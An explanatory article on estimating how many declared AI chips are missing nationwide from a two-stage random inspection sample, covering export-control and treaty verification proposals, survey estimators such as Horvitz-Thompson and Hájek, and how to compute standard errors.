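# Estimating how many AI chips are missing nationwide from a two-stage inspection sample

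## What is being counted, and how a two-stage inspection samples it

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A large data center can hold 50,000 or more, each with its own serial number. Inspectors looking for missing chips can rarely check every one in a country, but they can take a two-stage sample, in which they pick some data centers at random and then check some randomly picked chips in each. They can then use survey statistics to estimate the number missing nationwide from the discrepancies they find, and to work out how wrong that estimate might be.

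Governments want to know how many chips are missing mainly so they can enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still diverted hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). A treaty on AI would raise the same question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says states would have to verify, among other things, that no one holds hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside a monitored facility. Under that rule, even a small percentage of missing chips would matter. If a country with a million H100s lost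 track of 0.1% of them, the missing 1,000 would be about sixty times the limit.

The main obstacle to a full count is labor. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that an inspector would need under ten minutes for a chip that its owner mails in. At ten minutes each, a million chips would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 83 people, excluding travel to sites and opening servers. Existing inspectorates are much smaller than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, completed 1,840 end-use checks across all kinds of controlled goods in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

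### The total to be estimated

Inspectors start from a declared inventory, which is the list of sites and chip serial numbers that a state or company gives them. An unaccounted chip is one on that list that inspectors cannot find or identify at its listed place, and whose absence has no accepted explanation. The goal is to estimate T, the number of unaccounted chips across all declared sites, including those that nobody visits.

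It helps to write T site by site. Call the number of chips declared at a site N, and the share of them that is missing p. That share is the site's shortfall fraction, and it lies between 0 and 1. For a country with 150 sites,

T = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + … + N₁₅₀p₁₅₀.

A site with 50,000 declared chips and a shortfall fraction of 0.02 adds 1,000 missing chips to the total, T. A site with 1,000 declared chips adds that many only if all of them are missing. Chips that never appeared on any list add nothing to T.

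An empty slot in a rack is weak evidence of smuggling, because chips often leave their listed places for ordinary reasons, such as repair, scrapping or a move to another building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them per year. CNAS had earlier guessed at a failure rate of about 5%, based on a manufacturer's specification and a fivefold allowance for hard use. At these rates, a list of a million chips that is a year out of date could show 4,500 to 50,000 absent without any smuggling. That range includes the diversion CNAS wants inspectors to be able to catch, which is 10,000 chips, or roughly a large training cluster.

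This is why the definition depends on an accepted explanation, and why inspectors should decide what they will accept before they see any results. For a repair, they might ask for the shipping record and the replacement's serial number. If the owner has moved a chip to another declared site, someone can check that it is there. For a scrapped chip, there should be a disposal record or the dead chip itself. The registry that CNAS proposes would require owners to report chips they have resold, destroyed or lost, but a report of loss confirms only that the chip is gone and doesn't explain where it went, so the chip remains unaccounted for.

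### How a visit runs

Inspectors need the list, fixed as of a stated date, before the owner learns which sites they will visit. Otherwise the owner could remove the missing chips from it. The US government has no such list readily available for exported American chips. Avellar and Grunewald point out that license applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not the chips in a building today, and that the general recordkeeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only data centers with a special authorization, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

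Inspectors sort the sites on the list into size classes, and a computer picks a set number of sites at random from each class. The chosen sites get short notice, since a long warning would leave time to bring chips back. For each chosen site, the computer picks serial numbers from that site's part of the list. Inspectors should reveal these numbers only once they are in the building, because a manager who knew in advance which 300 of 50,000 chips they would ask for could make sure those 300 were in place.

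The serial numbers have to come from the list and not from the racks. An inspector who walks down an aisle and picks machines at random will only ever pick machines that are there. Starting from the list, the inspector goes to the position shown on the site's rack map, has the server opened if necessary, and reads the number off the device. (A matching number is not proof of a genuine chip: US prosecutors allege that smugglers staged dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find.)

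The owner gets a fixed period to explain each mismatch, and the inspectors' report then records the chips they checked, the discrepancies, and the explanations. Some cases will stay open because a door was locked or nobody could produce a record, and these can outnumber the clear violations. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 38 "unfavorable", meaning they found signs of a violation, and 94 "unverified", meaning they could not complete the check. Under the definition used here, a listed chip that inspectors never get to see counts as unaccounted for. Inspectors should still record the reason separately, so that anyone who would treat such cases differently can recalculate the total.

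### Inclusion probabilities and the example country

A chip's inclusion probability is the chance, fixed before the draw, that the chip is sampled. In a two-stage sample, this is the chance that inspectors visit the chip's site, multiplied by the chance that they then pick that chip from those listed there. For example, a hypothetical country might declare 1,000,000 chips at 150 sites, and inspectors might visit 20 of those sites and check 300 chips at each, for a total of 6,000.

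| | Large sites | Medium sites | Small sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 10 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| Chips at each site | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | |
| Chips in the class | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sites visited | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that a site gets a visit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | |
| Chance of a check for each chip at a visited site | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.3 | |
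| Overall chance of a check | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | |
| Chips checked | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 6,000 |

Inspectors are certain to enter a large site, but they check only 6 of every 1,000 chips there. They will probably never enter any given small site, but if they do, they check nearly a third of its chips. The chance of entering a site and the share of chips checked there offset each other exactly, so every chip in the country has the same overall chance of being checked, 0.006.

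The design weight of a checked chip is one divided by its inclusion probability. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.006, or about 167, so each checked chip represents about 167 declared ones. The exact weights of the 6,000 checked chips add up to one million, which matches the number of chips on the list, as it should.

The weights are equal because the inspectors divided their visits among the three classes (10, 8 and 2) in proportion to the number of chips in each. The estimate would work just as well with a different division, provided each class was given the right weight. For example, if the inspectors visited five small sites instead of two, a chip at a small site would have a 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 chance of being sampled, and a weight of about 67.

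Sampling in two stages means inspectors visit only 20 of the 150 sites. If they instead drew 6,000 serial numbers from the whole national list, each chip would have the same 0.006 chance of being drawn and the arithmetic would be much simpler, but the sample would include about six chips at every small site, and inspectors would have to travel to practically all 150 sites. The two-stage sample gives less information, because inspectors never enter the other 130 sites, which hold 418,000 of the declared chips, and everything they learn about the hundred small sites comes from two of them.

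These weights are used in design-based inference, which treats the set of missing chips as fixed and the inspectors' draw as the only source of randomness. Inspectors don't have to assume that chips vanish independently of one another or at the same rate everywhere, which would be a poor assumption about smuggling. But every chip on the list must have a known inclusion probability above zero, and inspectors must go to the sites that are drawn. If they swap an awkward site for a convenient one, they no longer know the probabilities.

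### Proposals for random checks

Several authors have proposed checking chips at random, most of them to catch smuggling and some to support a treaty. In an early version from CNAS (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security would draw chip IDs from a central registry every two weeks, and the owners would have to submit those chips for inspection, perhaps by mailing them to a nearby US government office. If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, each random check has a 1% chance of selecting a missing one, and CNAS gives 229 as the number of checks needed for about a 90% chance of selecting at least one. Avellar and Grunewald discuss the mail-in idea as "random return requests", with a deadline of perhaps 24 to 48 hours. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes random audits of a chip register, arguing that a frontier training run needs so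 many chips that inspectors would not have to audit every one.

These schemes draw chips straight from a national list. Other proposals sample chips within a data center, which is closer to a two-stage sample. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that countries report their data centers and the chips in them, and that inspectors then confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, on-site inspectors also physically check the serial numbers of a random sample. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that accredited private auditors visit a data center, check the number of servers and pick a few at random to examine more closely. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting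 a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors go more often to the sites with more chips.

Related treaty proposals include parts of this procedure. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors catalog chip identifiers and match them to declared inventories. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that inspectors could adapt the methods already used to account for nuclear material.

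The calculations by CNAS and Grunewald cover whether inspectors would detect a diversion at all. Estimating how many chips are missing also requires weighting what the inspectors find.

US law does not yet require random checks of this kind, and the leading bill, the Chip Security Act, might not either. It is one of three chip-security bills under consideration for this year's defense authorization act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several options, along with methods such as location signals from the chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" need not mean random.

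The checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security already makes cannot be used to estimate a national diversion rate. Of 676 checks, 38 (about 5.6%) were rated unfavorable, but specialists had picked the shipments to check because they looked risky, and each specialist chose differently. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that one searched transactions 12 months old, another went back as far as five years, and they kept no supporting records of how they had chosen. Without known inclusion probabilities, design weights cannot be calculated, so the 5.6% describes only those 676 checks.

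No government or research group appears to have published a national estimate of missing AI chips based on a probability sample. The existing totals are estimates of smuggling based on other kinds of evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for instance, uses simulations built on indictments and press reports.

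## Scaling sampled discrepancies up to a national total

Suppose the inspectors in the example country cannot account for 12 of the 6,000 chips they check: 3 at one large site, 6 at one medium site and 3 at one small site. Each checked chip represents about 167 declared ones, so the estimated number of chips missing nationwide is 12 × 167, or about 2,000.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator multiplies each sampled discrepancy by its design weight and adds up the results to estimate the national total. Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952, but Rao points out in *Interplay Between Sample Survey Theory and Practice* that Narain had found the same formula a year earlier. Rao argues that it should carry all three names.

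### One stage, then two

Give every chip k on the declared list a score yₖ, which is 1 if the chip is unaccounted for and 0 if it is not. The true total, T, is the sum of these scores over the whole list. If πₖ is the chip's inclusion probability, the estimate is

T̂ = the sum of yₖ ÷ πₖ over all the checked chips.

Only missing chips add to the estimate, each by its design weight, 1/πₖ. If inspectors drew 6,000 serial numbers directly from a national list of a million chips, every πₖ would be 0.006, and 12 missing chips would give an estimate of 12 ÷ 0.006 = 2,000 missing nationwide. Multiplying the missing share of the sample, 0.2%, by a million gives the same result.

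The division matters more when the probabilities differ. *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a lesson from a Penn State statistics course, gives the example of a survey of job openings that samples large firms more often than small ones. Large firms have more openings, so a plain average over the sampled firms would be too high. Dividing each firm's figure by its chance of selection corrects for this.

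In a two-stage sample, inspectors don't know how many chips are missing even at the sites they visit, because they check only 300 at each. The textbook chapter *Multistage sampling* therefore applies the same principle twice. Inspectors first estimate the number missing at each visited site, then divide that number by the site's own chance of getting a visit, and add up the results. If site i has Nᵢ declared chips, and inspectors check nᵢ of them and find mᵢ missing, then

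T̂ = the sum of (Nᵢ × mᵢ ÷ nᵢ) ÷ πᵢ over all the visited sites,

where πᵢ is now the site's inclusion probability. For the example country, the calculation goes like this:

| | Missing among checked chips | Estimated missing at the site | Chance of a visit | Added to the national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | 3 of 300 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| One medium site | 6 of 300 | 200 | 0.2 | 1,000 |
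| One small site | 3 of 300 | 10 | 0.02 | 500 |
| The other 17 visited sites | 0 of 5,100 | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | 12 of 6,000 | 710 | | 2,000 |

The small site is probably missing only about 10 chips, but it adds as much to the national estimate as the large site, which is probably missing 500. Inspectors visit every large site but only one in 50 small sites, so the small site's missing chips are multiplied by 50. Of the estimated 2,000 missing chips, only 710 are at sites that inspectors visited. The estimate places the other 1,290 at medium and small sites that they did not visit.

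### Why the estimate is right on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the samples that inspectors could have drawn equals the true total. The proof for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator takes a few lines. Let Iₖ be 1 if chip k ends up in the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then a sum over every chip on the list, whether or not anyone checked it:

T̂ = the sum of Iₖ × yₖ ÷ πₖ over all declared chips.

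Only Iₖ depends on the draw, since the missing chips are missing whichever sites the computer picks. Across all possible draws, Iₖ is 1 in a share πₖ of them, so its average is πₖ. Replacing Iₖ by its average gives

average of T̂ = the sum of πₖ × yₖ ÷ πₖ = the sum of yₖ = T.

The same proof applies to a two-stage sample, even if chips go missing together. If a manager sells a whole rack at once, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

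The proof also shows why every chip's selection probability must be above zero and why inspectors must not skip selected sites. A chip with no chance of selection drops out of the sum (a later section covers chips that no list contains). If inspectors skipped a remote site half the times the computer selected it, that site would on average contribute only half of its missing chips to the estimate.

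The number of chips inspectors check at a site must not depend on what they find there. Suppose 1% of the chips at a large site are missing, and an inspector who could check up to 300 stops at the first missing one and estimates the missing share as one divided by the number checked. Over many such visits, the estimates would average about 4.6%. Chauvet and Vallée (2019), in *Inference for two-stage sampling designs*, also assume that the way inspectors pick chips inside a site does not depend on which other sites they drew. Setting the number at 300 per site in advance meets both requirements.

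Even when these conditions hold, being unbiased says nothing about any single estimate. In the example country, each missing chip that inspectors find adds about 167, so the estimate can be 0, 167, 333 and so on. If exactly 100 chips were missing, ten from each large site, inspectors would find none of them in about 55% of draws, and in the remaining draws their estimate would be too high. (The next section covers the standard error, which measures how far a typical estimate is from the truth.)

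### Two other estimators

Inspectors could also draw sites with replacement, so that the same site could be picked more than once. The computer would make 20 separate draws from the 150 sites, with each site's chance of being picked proportional to the number of chips it declared. Hansen and Hurwitz published an estimator for this kind of sampling in 1943. For each draw, inspectors divide the estimated number of chips missing at the site by the site's chance of being picked on a single draw. They then average the 20 results to estimate the national total.

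With these probabilities, the estimate is a million times the average shortfall fraction over the 20 draws. If inspectors found shortfalls of 1%, 2% and 1% on three draws and none on the other 17, the average would be 0.2% and the estimate would again be 2,000.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator also works for draws with replacement, but it can be much less precise there because it counts a site only once, however often it is drawn. In an example from Penn State, three farms produce 42 units of wheat in total. A surveyor makes two draws with replacement, and the farms' chances on each draw are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The Hansen-Hurwitz and Horvitz-Thompson estimators both average exactly 42 over the possible samples, but the variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is 34.67 for Hansen-Hurwitz and 146.46 for Horvitz-Thompson. For example, when the first farm is drawn twice, Hansen-Hurwitz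 gives 36.67 and Horvitz-Thompson gives 21.57. Penn State doesn't recommend either estimator in general, and considers both acceptable when the quantity of interest is proportional to the selection probabilities.

Drawing data centers with replacement can leave large sites uninspected. Each large site holds 5% of the declared chips, so it has a 36% chance of never coming up in 20 draws. On average, inspectors would miss between three and four of the ten large sites and visit some others twice. The example country's inspectors instead visit every large site once, which makes Horvitz-Thompson the natural estimator.

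The design does borrow something else from Hansen and Hurwitz. They favored larger clusters in the first stage, then sampled within each cluster at a rate that gave every unit the same overall chance of selection (Rao, 2011, *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*). This also gave interviewers roughly equal workloads, as checking 300 chips per site does for inspectors.

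The third estimator, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, is a ratio. Inspectors add up the weights of the missing chips in the sample, divide by the weights of all the checked chips, and multiply by the number of chips on the list:

T̂ = 1,000,000 × (sum of the weights of missing checked chips) ÷ (sum of the weights of all checked chips).

In the example country, this also gives 2,000. The weights of the 6,000 checked chips add up to exactly a million in every possible draw, so the division and the multiplication cancel. The sum is always the same because all sites within a size class are equally large, which would be unusual in practice.

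Suppose instead that the 40 medium sites vary in size, and that the eight the computer draws hold 96,000 chips rather than the expected 80,000. If 1% of the chips are missing everywhere, the medium sites are missing 4,000 in total. If inspectors find exactly 1% missing at all eight sites, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 960 ÷ 0.2 = 4,800. The Hájek estimator, applied to the medium sites alone, corrects for the oversized draw. The sampled chips' weights add up to 480,000, but the medium sites have only 400,000 chips, so the estimator reduces the estimate by a sixth, to the correct total of 4,000.

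This correction introduces a slight bias. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, follow a standard textbook in listing three situations where the Hájek estimator has lower variance than Horvitz-Thompson: the values vary little from unit to unit, the sample size varies by chance, or units with large values have small inclusion probabilities. They also compared the two estimators in simulations with inclusion probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The mean squared error of Horvitz-Thompson was about 4.3 times that of Hájek when units had a 60% to 90% chance of having the trait being measured, but only 1.6 times when they had a 10% to 40% chance. Missing chips are probably much rarer than that, so inspectors should expect to gain less from switching to Hájek.

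The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is more accurate than the Hájek estimator when the values are roughly proportional to the inclusion probabilities. In *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, Strief and Meeden drew 500 samples from an artificial population of this kind. The average error was 4.6 for Horvitz-Thompson and 5.1 for a version with rescaled weights, which amounts to the Hájek estimator. When they broke the proportionality by adding 400 to every value, the Horvitz-Thompson error rose to 9.0, while the error of the rescaled version stayed at 5.1.

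### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is a story by Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*. A circus owner needs a rough total weight for 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. The owner proposes weighing Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample, so they agree to give Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the other 49 elephants a 1/4,900 chance.

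The statistician loses the job because of the following calculation. Sambo is selected, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If Jumbo, the big elephant, had been selected, the estimate would have been Jumbo's weight times 4,900.

Suppose the herd weighs 200 tonnes, Sambo weighs 4 tonnes and Jumbo weighs 6. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes if Sambo is drawn and 29,400 tonnes if Jumbo is. The average over all possible draws is exactly 200 tonnes, as the proof shows, but no single draw gives an estimate close to that. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) makes the same point with a plot of the estimates from every possible sample.

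Something similar happens in the example country if the owner of one small site has sold all 1,000 of its chips and no others are missing. In 98% of draws, inspectors don't visit that site, so they estimate that no chips are missing. In the other 2%, all 300 of the chips they ask to see there are missing, so they put the site's loss at 1,000 and add 1,000 ÷ 0.02 = 50,000 to the national estimate. The average estimate is 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000, which is correct, but each estimate is either 1,000 too low or 49,000 too high.

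Checking more chips at the empty site wouldn't improve the estimate. Even if inspectors looked for all 1,000, their estimate would still be 50,000, because the uncertainty is about the 98 small sites they didn't visit. Chauvet and Vallée prove more generally that, under certain conditions, the estimate approaches the true total as the number of sampled sites grows, but may not if inspectors only check more units at a fixed number of sites.

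The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that Basu's example destroys the design-based theory of surveys. Rao calls this "rather unfortunate", because the example uses a bad design, with selection probabilities unrelated to the elephants' weights. Sambo, an average elephant, is 4,851 times as likely to be selected as Jumbo. In Rao's view, the theory's founders had clearly stated when the estimator was appropriate. In 1955, for instance, Godambe had shown that it performs best among unbiased estimators when the values and the inclusion probabilities are both roughly proportional to the same measure of size.

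The example country partly meets this condition. A large site holds 50 times as many chips as a small one, and inspectors are 50 times as likely to visit it. If the missing chips are mostly failed ones that nobody recorded, bigger sites probably have proportionally more of them, and the estimator should do well. But smugglers have no reason to take chips in proportion to a site's size. Rao gives the example of a survey that selects farms by area to count poultry, which has little to do with area, and says the estimator is very inefficient there. It may be similarly inefficient for diverted chips.

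Hájek himself proposed using a ratio. The owner has a list of the elephants' old weights, so the statistician can multiply their total by the ratio of the selected elephant's present weight to its old weight. This gives 50 times Sambo's present weight if Sambo is selected, as the owner wanted, and it still gives a sensible answer if Jumbo is selected, provided that Jumbo has grown in about the same proportion as the others.

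The Hájek estimator doesn't help with the empty small site if inspectors have only the declared chip counts to work with. In the sample, 300 of 6,000 equally weighted chips are missing, or 5%, and 5% of a million is again 50,000. To do better, inspectors would need a second figure for every site, one that tracks its missing chips as closely as an elephant's old weight tracks its new one.

Another option is to limit the largest weights. Zong, Zhu and Zou (2019), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*, warn that a few very small inclusion probabilities can make the variance very large. They propose a threshold to reduce the influence of such probabilities, accepting some bias in return for a smaller mean squared error. If inspectors treated a small site's 0.02 chance of a visit as 0.1, the empty site would add 10,000 chips to the estimate instead of 50,000. But on average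 the estimate would then include only a fifth of the chips missing from small sites, and a smuggler who learned of the rule could target those sites.

In *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, Berger (2024) thinks many of these replies miss Basu's point. Berger argues that Basu was criticizing only the usual reason for trusting the estimator, that it is unbiased, and not its practical use. Survey statisticians have largely conceded this. Rao says they do not insist on unbiased estimators, because doing so often makes the mean squared error much larger than necessary.

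The empty site shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the inspectors agree in advance that if they find an empty small site, they will visit 20 more, drawn at random from the other 98, and use only those 20 to estimate what is missing from the 98. If just one site is empty, their estimate will be 0 in 98% of draws and 1,000 in the other 2%. It averages 20 when the true total is 1,000, so it is badly biased, but it is never more than 1,000 off, and the mean squared error falls from 49 million to 980,000. If many small sites were empty, the extra visits would probably reveal that.

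Inspectors who want to keep the estimate unbiased can instead plan to visit ten small sites from the start. This requires eight more visits in every round, and a site found empty then adds 10,000 chips to the national estimate of missing chips.

### Estimating missing computing power

A count of missing chips gives an old processor the same weight as a new one that may be several times as fast. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets its limit in H100 equivalents, and inspectors have to estimate missing computing power to compare a diversion with a limit like that.

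They can do this by changing the score. A missing chip now gets its performance value cₖ, such as its speed relative to an H100, instead of 1, and a chip that is present still gets 0. The estimate becomes

Ĉ = the sum of cₖ × yₖ ÷ πₖ over all the checked chips.

The estimator is still unbiased, because the proof never uses the fact that the scores are 0 or 1. As Rao recounts, Hartley showed in 1959 that surveyors can use the same formula to estimate the total for any subgroup by setting the scores of everything outside it to zero. Inspectors could use this method to estimate how many chips of one model are missing.

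Suppose, with invented values, that the example country has a newer model worth 2 H100s and an older one worth 0.5. The 12 missing chips then might break down like this:

| | Newer chips missing | Older chips missing | H100s' worth in the sample | Added to the national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large site | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Medium site | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Small site | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 250 |
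| Total | 5 | 7 | 13.5 | 2,250 |

The estimated 2,000 missing chips have the computing power of 2,250 H100s. The large site and the small site each add 500 chips to the count, but the large site adds four times as much computing power. Hartley's method gives an estimate of 5 ÷ 0.006, or about 833, missing newer chips.

The performance values have to come from the declared list because inspectors can't examine missing chips. If the owner listed newer chips as older ones and then sold them, the estimate would be too low. Inspectors can get some idea of how common such misreporting is by comparing the model of each chip they find with its entry on the list.

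For computing power, the Hájek estimator can differ from Horvitz-Thompson because the mix of chip models varies from sample to sample. Suppose the whole list totals 1,200,000 H100s' worth, but the weighted sample totals 1,260,000 because it happened to include more of the newer chips. The Hájek estimator scales the estimate down in proportion, from 2,250 to about 2,143. This probably improves the estimate if newer and older chips go missing at similar rates, but the improvement is less certain if smugglers take mainly newer ones.

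If computing power matters most, inspectors can also follow Godambe's reasoning and make a chip's chance of selection proportional to its performance. A newer chip with four times the performance of an older one at the same site would then be four times as likely to be checked, and every missing chip found would add the same amount of computing power to the estimate. The estimated number of missing chips would probably be less precise, though, because each missing older chip would count four times as much as a newer one.

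## How far the estimate can be off

The estimate of 2,000 missing chips has a standard error (the square root of its variance) of about 1,080, so the country could easily be missing 1,000 or 3,000 chips. Inspectors have to calculate the standard error from the same 6,000 checks that produced the estimate, so it can be badly wrong too.

### Choosing sites and choosing chips

The estimate varies because the computer could have picked other sites, and because it could have picked other chips at the same sites. A set of course notes, *Two-Stage Cluster Sampling Variance Derivation*, separates the two effects. Take a size class with A sites, of which inspectors visit a. Let S² be the variance, from site to site, of the number of chips missing. The choice of sites then contributes

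A² × (1 − a/A) × S² ÷ a

to the variance of the estimate. The middle factor is the share of sites that inspectors don't visit, so this part is zero for the large sites. The choice of chips contributes

(A/a) × (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_A),

where Vᵢ is the variance of the estimated number missing at site i. For a site with N declared chips, n of them checked, and a shortfall fraction p, it is approximately

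V = N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) ÷ n.

The computer draws each class separately, so the variances of the three classes simply add up.

Inspectors don't know S² or p, and have to put sample figures in their place. At the eight medium sites they visited, the estimated numbers missing are 200 and seven zeros, which have a variance of 5,000. The site formula gives 40² × 0.8 × 5,000 ÷ 8 = 800,000. For the chip term, inspectors add up the estimated V of each visited site and multiply by A/a. Only one visited medium site had chips missing, and its V is about 6,360, so the term is 5 × 6,360, or about 32,000. The same steps for the other classes give the first three rows of this table:

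| | Large sites | Medium sites | Small sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site term | 0 | 800,000 | 245,000 | 1,045,000 |
| Chip term | 82,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 115,000 |
| Estimated variance | 82,000 | 832,000 | 246,000 | 1,160,000 |
| Part due to the choice of sites | 0 | 673,000 | 188,000 | 861,000 |
| Part due to the choice of chips | 82,000 | 159,000 | 58,000 | 299,000 |

The square root of 1,160,000 is about 1,080.

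The last two rows differ from the first two because the site term includes some of the error from choosing chips. The estimate of 200 missing chips at the medium site comes from finding 6 missing out of 300, and another 300 chips might have given 133 or 267. This sampling error makes the visited sites look more different from one another than they are. The course notes show that the sample variance exceeds S² by the average V per site, so inspectors can estimate the excess and move it from the site term to the chip term. After this correction, the choice of sites accounts for about 80% of the variance in the medium and small classes.

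Checking more chips at the same sites would therefore help very little. If inspectors checked all 582,000 chips at the 20 sites they visited, the standard error would fall only from about 1,080 to 930. If they instead visited 16 medium and 4 small sites, still checking 300 chips at each, it would fall to about 730. That would take ten more visits but only 3,000 more checks.

### Why clustering matters

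The true standard error depends heavily on where the missing chips are. Suppose that exactly 2,000 are missing, and compare four ways of spreading them over the example country:

| Where the 2,000 chips are missing | Variance from the choice of sites | Variance from the choice of chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of the chips at every site | 0 | 318,000 | 560 |
| All from one large site | 0 | 318,000 | 560 |
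| All from one medium site | 16,000,000 | 259,000 | 4,030 |
| Every chip at two small sites | 97,000,000 | 0 | 9,850 |

If every site has the same fraction of its chips missing, it makes no difference which sites inspectors visit. The two-stage sample is then about as precise as drawing 6,000 serial numbers directly from the national list, which gives a standard error of about 575 chips however the missing chips are spread. But if all 2,000 missing chips are from one medium site, inspectors visit that site in only 20% of draws. In those draws they estimate that about 10,000 chips are missing nationwide, and in the other 80% they estimate zero.

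The estimate is less precise when missing chips are clustered at sites that inspectors may not visit. Clustering at large sites doesn't have this effect, because inspectors visit all of them. The estimate should therefore be reasonably precise for unrecorded failures, but the standard error can reach several thousand chips if smugglers empty whole racks at a few sites.

### Joint inclusion probabilities

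The formulas above assume that every site in a class has the same chance of a visit. For unequal chances, inspectors need joint inclusion probabilities. The joint inclusion probability of two chips, πₖₗ, is the chance that both end up in the same sample. Tillé, Qualité and Wilhelm (2017), in *Sampling Designs on Finite Populations with Spreading Control Parameters*, give the general variance of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

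variance of T̂ = the sum of (πₖₗ − πₖπₗ) × (yₖ ÷ πₖ) × (yₗ ÷ πₗ) over all pairs k, l.

The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each chip paired with itself, for which πₖₖ is πₖ. Only pairs of missing chips contribute, because y is zero for a chip that is present.

This formula shows the effect of clustering in another way. If the computer selected chips independently, any two would have a 0.006 × 0.006 = 0.000036 chance of both being in the sample. Two chips at the same small site have a chance of 0.02 × (300/1,000) × (299/999), or about 0.0018, 50 times as high. At a medium site the chance is 5 times as high, and at a large site it is almost the same as under independence. So each pair of missing chips at one small site adds a lot to the variance, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number missing.

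To estimate the variance from a sample, Horvitz and Thompson divided each term by πₖₗ and summed over the pairs that were actually in the sample. Sen, and separately Yates and Grundy, published an alternative in 1953 for designs with a fixed sample size. Inspectors can apply it to sites first. If t̂ᵢ is the estimated number missing at site i, the site term is

the sum of ((πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ) ÷ πᵢⱼ) × (t̂ᵢ ÷ πᵢ − t̂ⱼ ÷ πⱼ)² over all pairs of visited sites, each counted once.

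As Chauvet and Vallée show, inspectors then add a chip term. To calculate it, they divide each visited site's estimated V by that site's chance of being visited, then sum the results.

In the medium class, any two sites have a (8/40) × (7/39) = 0.0359 chance of both being visited, compared with 0.04 under independence. The first factor in the formula is therefore 0.114. The site with missing chips has a weighted estimate of 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 and the other seven visited sites have zero, so seven pairs differ, each by 1,000. The sum is 7 × 0.114 × 1,000², or 800,000, which matches the earlier site term. The two methods agree because every medium site has the same chance of a visit. The Sen-Yates-Grundy formula would also work if the sites varied in size and larger ones had a higher chance of a visit.

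### Negative and impossible variance estimates

A variance estimate can be negative even though the true variance can't be. Suppose inspectors visit two of four sites. Each site has a 0.5 chance of a visit, but sites 1 and 2 are neighbors, and the computer selects both in only 10% of draws. If inspectors get that pair, check every chip and find 50 missing at each site, dividing each count by 0.5 gives a weighted value of 100. The Horvitz-Thompson variance estimate is then 10,000 from the individual site terms minus 30,000 from the term for the pair, or −20,000. The Sen-Yates-Grundy estimate is zero because the two weighted values are equal.

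The Sen-Yates-Grundy estimate is never negative if no two units are more likely to be sampled together than they would be if sampled independently. *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) lists several designs that meet this condition, including simple random sampling within classes, which the example country uses for its sites. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) points out that designs that deliberately select clusters break the condition. A two-stage sample selects chips in clusters, so inspectors should apply the formula to sites, and then to chips within each site, but not to all 6,000 chips at once.

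A harder problem arises when some pairs of sites can never be in the same sample. Under systematic selection, the computer picks a random starting point on a list and then takes, say, every fifth site. This is simple and spreads the sample evenly along the list, but with 40 medium sites it allows only five possible samples. Two sites in the same possible sample have a joint selection probability of 0.2, and all other pairs have a probability of zero. Tillé and colleagues conclude that no unbiased estimate of the variance is possible, because most pairs can never be selected together.

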